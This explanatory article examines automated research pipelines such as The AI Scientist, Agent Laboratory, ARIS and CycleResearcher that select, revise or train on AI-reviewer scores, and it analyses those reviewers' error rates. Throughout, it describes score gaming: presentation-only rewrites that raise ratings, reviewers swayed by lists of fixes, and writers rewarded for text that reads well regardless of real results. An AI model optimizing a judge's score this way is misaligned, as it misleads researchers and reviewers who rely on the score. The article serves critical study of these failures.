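# Automated research pipelines optimized against AI reviewers and judges

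## What does it mean to optimize research against an AI reviewer?

A research pipeline is a system of language-model calls and tools that takes a topic and produces a finished research paper. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots, and it learns to write from large amounts of text. People who build these pipelines often call them AI scientists. An AI reviewer is a language model prompted or trained to review and score a paper as a conference referee would. Optimizing research against an AI reviewer means using that score to decide which ideas, experiments or drafts to keep. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns machine learning, where experiments already run on computers and don't need a laboratory.

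In a typical pipeline, one model call proposes an idea, another searches the literature, and another writes code. A tool runs the code, and further calls read the results and write a paper about them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses the next step itself in at least one stage of the research. A program that only generates hypotheses can qualify, but a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every step does not. A full pipeline runs from idea to manuscript.

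Automated research is older than language models. Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist" program was already forming hypotheses about yeast genes, testing them and interpreting the results, and it kept a machine-readable log of the hypotheses. Automated machine learning searched a fixed menu for the best model or settings, and measured success with a number that a computer could check. Ding and colleagues point out that in these systems the goal of the search usually came with a way to check it. Language models separated the two. A pipeline can now write a plausible paper on almost any computational topic, whether or not anything in the process checks the claims, and many pipelines rely on another language model's opinion instead of such a check.

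### How machine learning conferences review papers

AI reviewers imitate peer review at machine learning conferences. The field's most prestigious place to publish is usually an annual conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), rather than a journal. Authors submit an anonymous paper of about eight to ten pages, which the organizers assign to several volunteer referees, often three or four. Each referee writes a summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, asks questions and gives an overall score. Authors then reply, and referees may revise their scores. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection.

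Much of the work on AI reviewers borrows a scoring scale that runs from 1 to 10. A 6 usually means slightly above the bar for acceptance and a 5 slightly below it, so a one-point difference in the middle of the scale can decide whether a paper is accepted. Conferences use different scales and change them from year to year, which makes scores from different venues hard to compare. Referees also disagree, often by several points.

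Besides its main programme, a conference hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on narrow subjects, each with its own organizers. Workshops take short papers and unfinished work, review them more lightly, and generally accept a larger share. Researchers consider a workshop paper a much smaller credential than a main-conference paper, so acceptance at an ICLR workshop, for example, counts for much less than acceptance at ICLR itself.

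In manuscript-only review, the judge sees the paper but not the code, logs or data behind it, while artifact-aware review lets the judge inspect those too. Most conference review is in practice close to manuscript-only, since referees rarely run a paper's code and many submissions don't include any. An AI reviewer can work either way, depending on what its developers give it.

### Why people hand the job to a machine

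The ICLR 2026 organizers counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or nearly four reviews per paper (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*). Pipelines add to the load because they can produce drafts for as long as someone pays for the computing. A team whose pipeline wrote a hundred papers in a week would need about four hundred reviews to match the conference's ratio, and as many again after every change to the pipeline. An AI reviewer supplies them in minutes, with scores that let the team compare one version of its system with the next.

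Referees face a similar temptation. Liu and colleagues model it as a choice between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. Referees benefit from proxy assessment when the time it saves, multiplied by the workload, exceeds their personal gain from judging well plus any added disadvantage of the method. If authors who write mainly for acceptance add to the workload, each of them makes proxy assessment slightly more attractive to every referee, and proxy assessment can in turn reward such authors. The model is theoretical and its inputs are illustrative, so it can't predict what will happen at a particular conference, but it explains how a community could come to rely on superficial review without anyone acting in bad faith.

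### The score as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Here the goal is correct and useful research, and the proxy is the judge's score. An AI reviewer's score is often a proxy for another proxy, because developers commonly test it against the scores or decisions of human referees. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues against treating a human score as the right answer, describing it as the outcome of a process in which people short of time rely on rules of thumb.

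Their model puts this in symbols:

S = T + (1 − q)Δ

S is a paper's score, T its true scientific value, Δ the error in a quick judgement, and q the frequency with which referees verify a paper. The error disappears from the score when referees verify everything (q = 1) and enters it in full when they verify nothing (q = 0). The value of q depends on the number of claims that arrive, R, the resources needed to get decisive evidence on each, C, and how much checking the community can do, B. The ratio RC/B is the "verification pressure". Up to a pressure of 1, the community can keep up and q stays at 1. Above that, q is 1 divided by the pressure.

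The correlation between score and true value then works out as

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value across papers. Take r = 1, so that quick judgements contain as much error as signal. With twice as many claims as the community can check, the correlation is about 0.89, and with four times as many it is 0.80. If the error variance is four times as large, that second figure drops to 0.55. The formula is somewhat generous, because it blends a verified part and a guessed part into every paper's score. If each paper instead either gets a real check or gets none, the term (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q and the 0.80 becomes 0.76.

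These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured q or r precisely at a real conference. For pipelines, the assumption that Δ averages zero across submissions and is unrelated to T matters more than the numbers. This is a fair starting point for papers written with no particular judge in mind, but it fails for a batch picked because the judge scored it highly, since papers the judge overrated are more likely to be picked.

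### Measuring, filtering and steering

How far this problem goes depends on what someone does with the score. If a team finishes a set of papers, sends them all to an AI reviewer and publishes the average, it is using the score as a measurement. The score doesn't affect any of the papers, and if experts grade a random sample, the team can estimate how far off the AI reviewer tends to be.

Suppose the pipeline writes ten drafts on a topic and the team submits the one the AI reviewer scores highest. This form of filtering is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates. Suppose also that all ten drafts are equally good and a perfect referee would give each a 5. The AI reviewer is imperfect but accurate on average, and it scores them 4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2, 5.3, 5.6 and 6.2, for a mean of 5. The team submits the draft that scored 6.2, which appears to clear the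 bar for acceptance though it is no better than the other nine.

Choosing the top-scoring draft raised the score by 1.2 points in this example, even though no one trained a model or wrote any of the drafts to please the judge. All of the gain came from the judge's errors. Filtering therefore counts as optimization. In a real batch the drafts would also differ in quality, so the top scorer would usually be better than a random draft. How much better would depend on how much of the spread in scores reflects quality rather than error.

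Steering goes further and uses the score to shape how papers are produced. A pipeline might rank ideas with an AI reviewer before running any experiments. It might also run a revision loop, rewriting a paper in response to the judge's comments and keeping the versions that score higher. Developers can even train the underlying model on the scores. The AI Scientist, an early full pipeline from 2024, included a simulated peer review of its own papers. In a revision loop, the prose is usually the easiest thing to change. A presentation-only revision changes a paper's framing and writing but not its methods, data or results, so the research has not improved even if the score goes up.

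Measuring a pipeline with an AI judge easily turns into optimizing the pipeline against that judge. A developer scores a batch of papers, edits the pipeline's instructions, scores a new batch and keeps the edit if the average has risen. Each batch looks like a measurement on its own, but after fifty rounds the developer has tuned the pipeline to the judge by hand, and the final average no longer measures the same thing as the first.

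### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this difficulty, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. When Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, economists were arguing over whether the amount of money people chose to hold depended in a stable way on incomes and interest rates. The Bank asked him to find out. In *Whither Now?*, an essay on his own career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the results, which appeared in 1970, suggested a quite stable relationship for both narrow money and broad money, a wider total that includes interest-bearing deposits.

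The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control money growth through interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of system, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. Some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back. The total for broad money rose and was accurate, but it no longer had the same relationship to the rest of the economy.

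Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart was struck that the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into a joking footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that if a government tries to use an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which had invited him, lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. Goodhart found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on a minor footnote.

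The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which discusses the growing audit of British higher education. Taking up a remark by Keith Hoskin, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was examinations. Once everyone expects to get an upper second, an employer can learn little about any one student from the grade.

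Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but also more absolute. A measure can lose some reliability under pressure and still be useful, and You and colleagues get a correlation of 1 in their model, however noisy the proxy, as long as referees can check everything. For research pipelines, it is enough to say that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimize for it, and that experiments are needed to find out how much less. In a small example from peer review, researchers at NeurIPS 2024 tested a language-model assistant that helped authors comply with the conference's checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could also satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications.

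An AI reviewer can fail in the same way as Goodhart's equation. Its developers compare its scores with human decisions on past papers and find a reasonable match, but those papers were written for human referees. A pipeline that keeps whatever the AI reviewer scores highest produces papers under different conditions, so the match on past papers is weak evidence about the new ones. The same problem affects the false positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving rejection that the reviewer accepts. If a reviewer accepts 20 out of 100 bad papers that nobody optimized against it, its false positive rate on bad papers that survived several rounds of its own feedback could be a good deal higher than 20%.

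A programmatic fitness function is a more reliable source of scores than an AI reviewer. It is a program that runs a candidate and computes its score, such as test accuracy or running time. In FunSearch, for example, a language model proposes programs for mathematical problems, and an evaluator runs each program and scores it. An AI reviewer is a learned judge, a model whose scores come from training rather than from a fixed computation, and it grades a description of the work.

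Optimizing against a learned judge can still improve research. A reviewer that complains about a missing baseline may prompt a pipeline to run one, which makes the paper better. Trouble starts with overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse. The judge's score alone cannot show when a pipeline has reached that point, because it rises whether the experiments got better or the drafts moved closer to what the judge overrates.

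## Where does a judge's score steer a research pipeline?

The AI Scientist uses language models as judges at almost every step, and its developers have published enough detail to show where each judge is used. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with university researchers in Britain and Canada. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that needs less human-written code. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both.

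The *Nature* paper calls the older design template-based. People supply a small working program, such as one that trains a little language model on Shakespeare's works, and the pipeline modifies it. In the newer, template-free design, the pipeline writes its own starting code and searches through many variants of an experiment. The two designs use judges in different places.

### Choosing ideas

The template-based version starts from one or two example ideas and prompts a model to add more. For each new idea, the model writes a title and an experimental plan, then rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The model is instructed to be cautious and realistic, but its marks can still be high. It gave 9, 8 and 8 to one idea about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. After the pipeline ran the experiments and wrote the paper, its own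 AI reviewer gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection. Lu and colleagues (2024) use this example to illustrate a known bias in language models' judgements.

It's less clear how much the marks affect which ideas go forward. In the *Nature* paper, the pipeline selects a "promising" idea from its archive, but the description of the method gives no formula or cut-off. In the 2024 runs, the marks seem to have had little effect. The diffusion runs with Claude Sonnet 3.5 began with 51 ideas, of which 49 passed a novelty check and 38 got through their experiments. All 38 became papers, and from these counts, low marks don't appear to have removed any ideas. The template-free version drops the marks. Its proposals have fields for a hypothesis, related work, experiments and risks, and the model rereads each proposal for quality, novelty and feasibility before rewriting it.

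The novelty check does remove ideas. A model prompted to be a harsh critic searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and decides from the abstracts whether an idea is new. Claude Sonnet 3.5 rejected 2 of its 51 diffusion ideas and Llama 3.1 405B rejected 20, but each model was checking its own proposals, so these rates can't show which one had better ideas. Papoyan (2025), in *AI Scientist in Practice*, replicated the process with eight full runs and found that simple keyword searches led to wrong verdicts on novelty, repeatedly for well-established concepts such as micro-batching, a standard way of training on small groups of examples.

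### Choosing experiments

In the template-based version, no judge chooses between competing experiments. A coding assistant plans up to five, runs them in order, and gets up to four more attempts when one fails. It can change the plan as it sees the results.

The template-free version replaces this sequence with a tree search, a method that branches out from a starting point and spends more effort on the branches that look best. Each node in the tree is one version of an experiment, with its code, measurements and plots. The search runs through four stages:

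1. A preliminary investigation gets a simple version of the idea working.
2. Hyperparameter tuning adjusts settings such as the learning rate.
3. The main research agenda tests the idea itself.
4. Ablation studies remove or vary parts of the method to see which ones matter.

At each node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code, and a Python interpreter runs it. If the code crashes, the pipeline labels the node "buggy", which requires no opinion. If the code runs, the pipeline draws plots and passes them to GPT-4o, which has instructions to criticize them as a scientist would. Any issue it flags, from a misleading graph to a missing legend, also makes the node buggy, so an experiment with sound numbers and a careless plot can get the same label as one that crashed. With a preset probability, the search picks a buggy node to repair and uses any complaints about its plots in the repair.

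GPT-4o guides the search's choice among nodes without bugs by comparing their performance metrics, how training progressed and the quality of their plots. This is a best-first search, since it extends whichever candidate currently looks strongest. Yamada and colleagues (2025) took the idea from AIDE, a system for machine learning engineering tasks that gives each node a single number, such as accuracy on held-out data, and uses it to decide which node to extend next. The AI Scientist kept the tree but replaced the number with a judge's overall impression. The change makes sense because open-ended research rarely has one metric that everyone agrees on in advance, but it also lets the look of a plot influence which line of research continues.

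At the end of each stage, an evaluator model compares the nodes at the tips of the branches and picks one as the root of the next stage. This choice is the hardest in the search to undo, because the pipeline permanently abandons the other branches. If GPT-4o passes over a promising branch during a stage, the pipeline can still explore it later in that stage.

A supplement to the *Nature* paper by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, prints the instructions behind these steps. During the search, one model reads the code and results and names the biggest problem to fix next. Its instructions forbid it to raise a lack of statistical rigour, because the pipeline later reruns selected experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a run, and reports the mean and spread. Yamada and colleagues (2025) place these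 reruns at the end of a stage, after the evaluator has picked a winner. The reruns can show that the winner was partly lucky, but they can't bring back a better experiment that lost to it because of a single unlucky run.

Even the measurements that a program computes depend partly on a model's choices. According to the supplement, the second stage ends when the code beats a baseline on metrics that the model defined right after it came up with the idea. The main text instead requires that the training curves have levelled off and that the code has run on at least two datasets.

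Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* that common search rules do not separate the merit of a hypothesis from the quality of its execution, so a promising idea in a rough first version ranks below a modest idea that has been refined several times. In their alternative, a reasoning model reads the logs of earlier attempts, judges whether a failure came from a bad idea or a faulty implementation, and chooses what to build on. On a set of tasks where a program learns by trial and error with only partial information, a small model that kept training during the search rediscovered the best human solution, which the ordinary search rules had pruned. The approach still relies on a model's judgement, but that judgement draws on evidence of why an experiment failed as well as its score.

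### Revising the draft

The template-based version writes a paper section by section, rereading each section once as it goes, and then makes a final pass to cut repetition. The developers call this reflection. Unlike a revision loop, it doesn't score the old and new versions and keep the better one, so a rewrite replaces the old version whether or not it is an improvement.

In the template-free version, a reasoning model writes the whole paper and then revises it over several cycles using outside comments, which come from a program that checks the formatting and from the vision model. The vision model checks whether each figure matches its caption and the text that refers to it, whether labels are readable, and whether the appendix repeats a figure from the main text. Most of these checks concern presentation. Matching a caption to its figure also bears on accuracy, but this check can miss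 errors. Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that one paper they submitted to a workshop still had a caption that misinterpreted the curve it described.

People also did some of the selecting. For that workshop submission, the team picked three of the roughly forty ideas the pipeline had generated, ran the pipeline several times on each, and chose the best manuscript for each idea, which is best-of-n selection with human judges.

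### What the Automated Reviewer does

The Automated Reviewer is a separate component that the developers use mainly to grade finished papers. It reads the PDF and follows the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, scoring soundness, presentation and contribution, giving an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommending acceptance or rejection. The pipeline collects five such reviews for each paper, and another model call combines them as area chair. The reviewer ran on GPT-4o in 2024 and on o4-mini in the *Nature* version. The developers report that the Automated Reviewer's decisions agree with those of human referees about as well as referees agree with one another. In 2024 a review cost between 25 and 50 cents, and producing a paper cost roughly $10 to $15.

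In its reported runs, The AI Scientist did not learn from its own reviews, though accounts of it often imply that it does. Sakana AI's announcement of the first version described a "continuous feedback loop" in which reviews help refine the current project and inform later ideas. In the 2024 preprint's design, the archive that the idea generator reads can also include the scores of earlier papers. But the team generated all its ideas at the start, before there were any reviews, so that many projects could run in parallel. Although the code released for the first version has an optional setting that passes a review to the writing model, asks for an improved text and then reviews the paper again, the workflows reported in 2024, 2025 and 2026 all end with the review. In the template-free version, the comments that reach the draft come from the vision model and the formatting checker.

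In the published experiments, the team used the Automated Reviewer as a measuring instrument. In 2024 they compared underlying models with it. On the diffusion template, papers from Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 3.82, those from GPT-4o 3.70, and those from Llama 3.1 405B 2.30. The *Nature* paper extends the comparison to models released over about two years, and scores rise with release date. The fitted trend accounts for about half the variation. Another comparison varied how many experimental nodes the tree search could explore, with 30 papers at each setting. Average scores rose with the number of nodes, on a chart that runs from 3.2 to 4.0.

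It's unclear how much of that second trend reflects better research. A larger budget lets the pipeline fix more bugs and run more tests, which should improve a paper. It also gives GPT-4o and the stage evaluator more candidates to choose from, and GPT-4o's criteria include the quality of the plots. The Automated Reviewer didn't make those choices, but it may favor some of the same features, and its score can't separate the two effects. Having experts blindly grade papers from small and large budgets would help.

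The reviewer's score has also supported at least one design decision. Lu and colleagues (2024) defend generating all the ideas up front partly by noting that the average review score didn't fall. That is a reasonable check for a single change, but repeating it over many changes amounts to tuning the pipeline by hand with the score as the target.

### Scoring drafts while writing them

Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system from researchers at the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University, uses an AI reviewer's scores to guide its writing. A person supplies the research idea, and the system does the literature review, the experiments and the report. Its paper-writing module drafts a skeleton of the report, then edits it a few lines at a time, checking that each new version still compiles into a readable document. The reviewer scores the versions, and the module builds on those that score highest.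 The developers adapted this reviewer from The AI Scientist, which used it to grade finished papers.

After the report is complete, three more AI reviewers comment on it, and a model in the role of a PhD student decides whether to finish or return to an earlier stage. Returning may lead to new experiments, so this step can improve the research itself, while the scoring inside the writing module can change only the text.

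Agent Laboratory's developers also asked people to assess its papers. The automated reviewers gave an average overall score of 6.1 out of 10, and the human reviewers gave 3.8. We would expect such a gap if the writing module had learned to exploit the automated reviewers' weaknesses, but those reviewers might overrate unoptimized drafts just as much. Comparing the human and automated scores of each paper's first and last drafts would show how much of the gap the writing module added.

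ARIS, short for "auto research in sleep", applies the same principle to papers that already exist. It is a collection of instruction files, called skills, for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. One skill runs two rounds of review and repair. In each round, a model from OpenAI reviews the compiled paper, the assistant makes the fixes, and the reviewer scores the new version. By default nobody checks the work between rounds, although the user can ask for a pause. According to the instruction file, in the copy published as Tessl's *auto paper improvement loop*, the score usually rises from 4 to 6 out of 10 in the first round, which repairs structural problems, and from 6 to 7 in the second, which repairs presentation. The file describes further rounds as having diminishing returns for "writing-only improvements". These figures are the developer's rules of thumb, and they suggest that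 rewriting alone can move this reviewer's verdict from clear rejection to acceptance.

ARIS's developers also report a run in which repeated review and revision raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5. They say the system ran new experiments and dropped claims that failed to hold up, so part of the gain may reflect better research. Such scores also depend on how much the reviewer knows about earlier rounds. Another copy of the skill, Open Skill Index's *Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep auto-paper-improvement-loop*, records a case in which the same reviewer continued from round to round and received a description of each set of changes. Its score rose from 3 to 8 over five rounds, but a reviewer in a fresh conversation then gave the paper a 3.

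If that observation holds up, the five-point gain came entirely from the conversation, and the reviewer was apparently scoring the list of fixes rather than the paper. This is a developer's informal note, not a controlled experiment, but the claim is easy to test. It is also a good reason to distrust any reported gain unless the final score came from a reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts. A September 2026 copy, wanshuiyin's *auto-paper-improvement-loop skill (ARIS)*, lists a protocol for keeping the reviewer independent and replaces the earlier reviewer, GPT-5.4, with GPT-6 Astra.

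### Training the writer on the score

Agent Laboratory and ARIS optimize one paper at a time and leave the underlying models unchanged. CycleResearcher, which a research team in China introduced in 2024, uses the reviewer's score to train the model that writes the papers. The team first trained an AI reviewer, CycleReviewer, on human conference reviews and a writer on published papers. The writer then produced several papers from the same starting material, and the reviewer scored them. The next round of training made the writer more likely to produce text like the high-scoring papers and less likely to produce text like the low-scoring ones. The team repeated the cycle with the updated writer.

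The developers report that the resulting papers averaged 5.36 in simulated peer reviews, compared with 5.24 for human-written preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. We can't tell from these averages how good the papers are, because the writer was rewarded in training for scoring well with an AI reviewer. Scores from judges not used in the training would be more informative. The training covered planning and writing but not running experiments, so a paper with invented results could earn the same reward as one with real results if they read equally well.

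Training also makes the effect of the score harder to see. A revision loop leaves a series of drafts that an auditor can compare, but after training, the writer has learned the reviewer's preferences and can follow them in a first draft that no judge has scored.

### Project APE

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), from the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, applies automated research to economics. Its AI system looks for a public policy whose effects it can estimate, collects existing data, runs the statistical analysis and writes a full paper. Like machine learning, economics suits this approach because much of the work needs no laboratory. Machine learning researchers can check many claims quickly by running the new method on a standard test, but no comparable test exists for an estimate of how a minimum wage change affected employment. That estimate depends on assumptions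 about what would have happened without the change, and a reader has to judge whether they are believable.

AI reviewers check APE's drafts for serious errors before they move on, and further reviews lead to revisions. The finished papers then enter a tournament against papers from leading economics journals. A language model reads two papers at a time and picks the better one, and a rating system ranks the papers from the results of many such comparisons.

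Pairwise comparison avoids some problems of a scale from 1 to 10. A judge that would give every paper a 7 has to choose a winner, and a general tendency to be generous cancels out when it applies to both papers. But the resulting rating only measures how often a paper beats the others in the pool, so a paper can climb the ranking because weaker ones have joined. The published papers tie the ranking to work that human referees have accepted, though they may have an unfair advantage, because the judge could have seen well-known articles, and praise for them, in its training data. That bias would make the AI-written papers look worse than they are.

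Claude writes the papers, and Google's Gemini judges the tournament. Using a different provider for the judge guards against a model favouring prose that resembles its own. ARIS separates writer and reviewer in the same way. The separation is probably only partial, since companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may have learned similar ideas of what a good paper looks like. A judge from another company can still prefer a confident, conventional paper to a correct one.

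Zampa's study of the project's papers points to one such preference, since the papers score higher on topics that the existing literature already covers densely. One explanation is that the papers on those topics really are better, because a well-studied question comes with established data, tested methods and many examples of how to write it up, all of which would help a pipeline avoid mistakes. Another is that the judge finds familiar arguments more convincing and has less to go on when a paper covers something new. The correlation fits both explanations, but the first would gain support if economists graded the papers blind and found the same difference between crowded and sparse topics.

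Under either explanation, a pipeline that picked its topics by past scores would drift towards questions that economists have already studied heavily, where one more paper usually adds less. The project would end up with a less useful collection of papers even if the judge scored each one correctly.

### Ordering the systems by strength of optimization

The table below orders uses of a judge from weakest to strongest by kind, not by intensity. For example, picking the best of a thousand drafts could exploit a judge's weak points more than two rounds of revision would. A system can appear more than once because most pipelines use several judges in different ways.

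| Use of the judge | Where it happens | What the judgement changes |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, in the reported runs; Project APE's tournament | Nothing in the papers, unless developers adjust the system in response |
| Gate | The AI Scientist's novelty check and its inspection of plots; Project APE's checks for serious errors | Which ideas, experiments or drafts go forward |
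| Best-of-n | GPT-4o's choice of experiments in The AI Scientist's tree search, and the evaluator at the end of each stage | Which experiment the paper reports |
| Revision loop | Agent Laboratory's paper-writing module; ARIS; the revisions in Project APE; an optional setting in The AI Scientist's 2024 code | The text of the paper, and sometimes the experiments |
| Training reward | CycleResearcher | The writing model itself |

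## How well does an AI reviewer's score track the quality of ordinary papers?

Every use of a judge in that table depends on its score being related to the paper's quality. Developers usually check this by running the reviewer on papers that people have already judged and counting how often the verdicts match. The AI Scientist's developers did this for their Automated Reviewer, and their figures also show which kinds of mistakes it makes.

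### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a decision

The Automated Reviewer fills in the NeurIPS review form five times for each paper, and another model call, acting as area chair, combines the results. In its standard form, its input is the raw text of the PDF, without the figures. On the NeurIPS scale, 5 means borderline accept and 4 means borderline reject.

All five reviews come from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini with identical instructions, and they differ only because its output is partly random. In tests by Yamada and colleagues, using five reviews instead of one cut the share of accepted papers that the reviewer wrongly rejected from 15% to 9%. Repetition removes some of the randomness, but a mistake that o4-mini makes consistently will appear in all five reviews, and the area chair probably won't correct it.

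### Agreement with conference decisions

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on ICLR submissions, whose accept and reject decisions are public. One set held 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and those decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data. The other set came from 2025, after that data ended. Their human benchmark was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. If we treat one committee's decisions as correct, we can measure how well the other committee reproduced them.

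The second committee reproduced the first committee's decisions only moderately well. It accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first committee accepted and 96 of the 558 that the first committee rejected. Measured against the first committee's decisions, its false positive rate was 0.17 and its miss rate was 0.52. The first committee had rejected nearly half of the papers that the second accepted.

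Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A coin flip gets 0.5. The human committees got 0.66, and the Automated Reviewer got 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on those from 2025. The small drop may mean that the model remembered some of the older decisions, though the margins of error overlap. During development, the same setup scored 0.77 in a comparison with about a dozen alternatives. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to produce a drop like that on the next test, although the margin of error on the 0.77 was wide enough to explain the drop by itself.

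Accuracy would be a poor guide here because a program that rejected every paper would score just as well. It would match 65% of the older ICLR decisions, the same as the Automated Reviewer, and 73% of the NeurIPS decisions, the same as the rate at which the two NeurIPS committees agreed.

The developers also report that their reviewer beats the human committees on F1 score, 0.62 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of acceptable papers it accepts, and it tends to be higher when more of the test papers are acceptable. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the older papers in the reviewer's test set, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. By my arithmetic, a human committee with unchanged error rates would score about 0.53 on the ICLR mix, so the different mix accounts for part of the gap. Most of the rest arises because the Automated Reviewer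 accepts papers more readily. It missed only 17% of accepted papers, but its false positive rate was 0.45 on the older papers and 0.52 on the 2025 papers, about three times the human rate.

### What these error rates would do to a batch of drafts

Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 drafts and 100 of them deserve acceptance. An AI reviewer that misses 17% of the good ones accepts 83. With a false positive rate of 0.45, it also accepts 405 of the 900 bad ones, so only 17% of the 488 accepted papers are good. A human committee with the NeurIPS error rates accepts 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so about 24% of its accepted papers are good. The committee rejects more than half of the good drafts, but it also accepts far fewer bad ones, which has a larger effect on the share of accepted papers that are good when most drafts are bad.

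The table repeats the calculation for other measured error rates. The last two rows come from the developers' comparison of alternative setups, where each rate has a margin of error of about 0.1.

| Reviewer | False positive rate | Share of good papers missed | Balanced accuracy | Good papers in the accepted pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 24% |
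| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 15% |
| o4-mini, standard instructions | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 17% |
| o4-mini, told to reject when uncertain | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 27% |

Telling o4-mini to reject when uncertain lowered the false positive rate to the human level and barely changed the balanced accuracy. Telling it to accept when uncertain raised the rate to 0.88. So the original rate of 0.45 reflects the developers' acceptance threshold more than o4-mini's ability to tell papers apart, and a team filtering a large batch of weak drafts should use a higher threshold.

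An AI reviewer's acceptance threshold can also shift unintentionally. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, had eight models review nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected. The strictest, GPT-4o, still accepted 72% of them. In Yamada and colleagues' comparison, which used different instructions and a different sample of ICLR papers, GPT-4o accepted only 3% of the rejected papers. Any false positive rate for GPT-4o as a reviewer should therefore be reported with the prompt used.

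The example treats conference decisions as the truth about which papers deserve acceptance, but the NeurIPS experiment shows that those decisions are unreliable. Some of the AI reviewer's "false positives" are surely decent papers that happened to draw referees who rejected them.

The second assumption is that error rates measured on human submissions carry over to a pipeline's drafts. Early drafts from The AI Scientist suggest they may not. Yamada and colleagues scored 269 papers from the template-based version in twelve batches, only one of which contained a score as high as 5. The reviewer rejected nearly everything, so its false positive rate on those papers must have been far below 0.45. The models that wrote them are now old, and a newer pipeline whose drafts read like conference submissions might get an error rate closer to the ICLR one. The developers directly compared the reviewer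 with human referees on three pipeline papers, the workshop submissions. The reviewer rated all three below the bar for a main conference. After the team adapted its instructions to workshop standards, it rated one above the bar, the same paper that the workshop's referees rated above their threshold. A random pick of one paper would have matched a third of the time.

### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

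The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a free website that gives authors feedback on their drafts. Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview* traces the idea to a student whose paper was rejected six times in three years, with a wait of about six months for each round of comments. The tool searches the web for related preprints, picks the most relevant, summarizes some of them in full, and then writes a review using those summaries. The Automated Reviewer does not search for related work and relies on what o4-mini learned in training.

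The model marks seven qualities, including originality, the soundness of the experiments and the clarity of the writing, and the tool uses a linear regression to turn the marks into a score from 1 to 10. Jiang and Ng fitted the regression to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested it on 147 others. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two referees put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The rank correlation was 0.42 between the AI score and one human referee's score, and 0.41 between two human referees' scores.

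With 147 papers, sampling error alone leaves the 0.42 anywhere from roughly 0.27 to 0.55, so the tool may be somewhat better or worse than a referee. A match at this level is also a modest achievement, because single referees are such noisy judges. Suppose each referee's score reflects a view that referees share plus an independent error. Then a correlation of 0.41 between two referees implies that each one correlates with the shared view at √0.41, or about 0.64. The AI score would correlate with it at 0.42 / 0.64, or about 0.66. The average of four referees would reach

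√(4 × 0.41 / (1 + 3 × 0.41)) ≈ 0.86

so on this rough model the AI score is worth about one referee and falls well short of a normal panel.

Running the AI reviewer four times is unlikely to close that gap, because AI reviewers tend to make the same points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human referees.

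Jiang and Ng also checked how well the score predicts acceptance. The AI score ranks an accepted paper above a rejected one about 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a single human score. They note that the comparison favours the human because the human's score helped determine the decision.

### A useful review and a valid score

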